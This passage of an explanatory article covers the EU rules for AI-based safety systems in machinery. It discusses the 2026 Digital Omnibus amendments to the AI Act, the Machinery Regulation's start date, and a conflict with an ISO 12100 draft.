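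France raised a separate problem at the same meeting. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are not practical. This appears to conflict with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Until this is resolved, a designer who wants to replace a fence with cameras should not assume that following the ISO standard will satisfy the law.

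### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI in many industries, and its rules for learned safety systems in machines overlapped with the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act by moving machinery to the part for products whose own laws will contain the AI requirements. The Council of the EU (2026) text gives simplification as the reason and calls for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

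Under the European Union amendments, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards for such AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act.

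The amendments did not postpone the Machinery Regulation itself. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation published in August by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. It also says the real effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes.

A learned safety system will need outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation up to 18 months before it has to meet the detailed AI requirements. A buyer in that period can write the missing requirements into the contract, for example by asking for the test results behind the claimed detection rate and for notice of every serious incident at other sites.

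The AI Act still applies directly to some AI in industrial plants, including safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The main duties for those systems start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a major model update could end the exemption.
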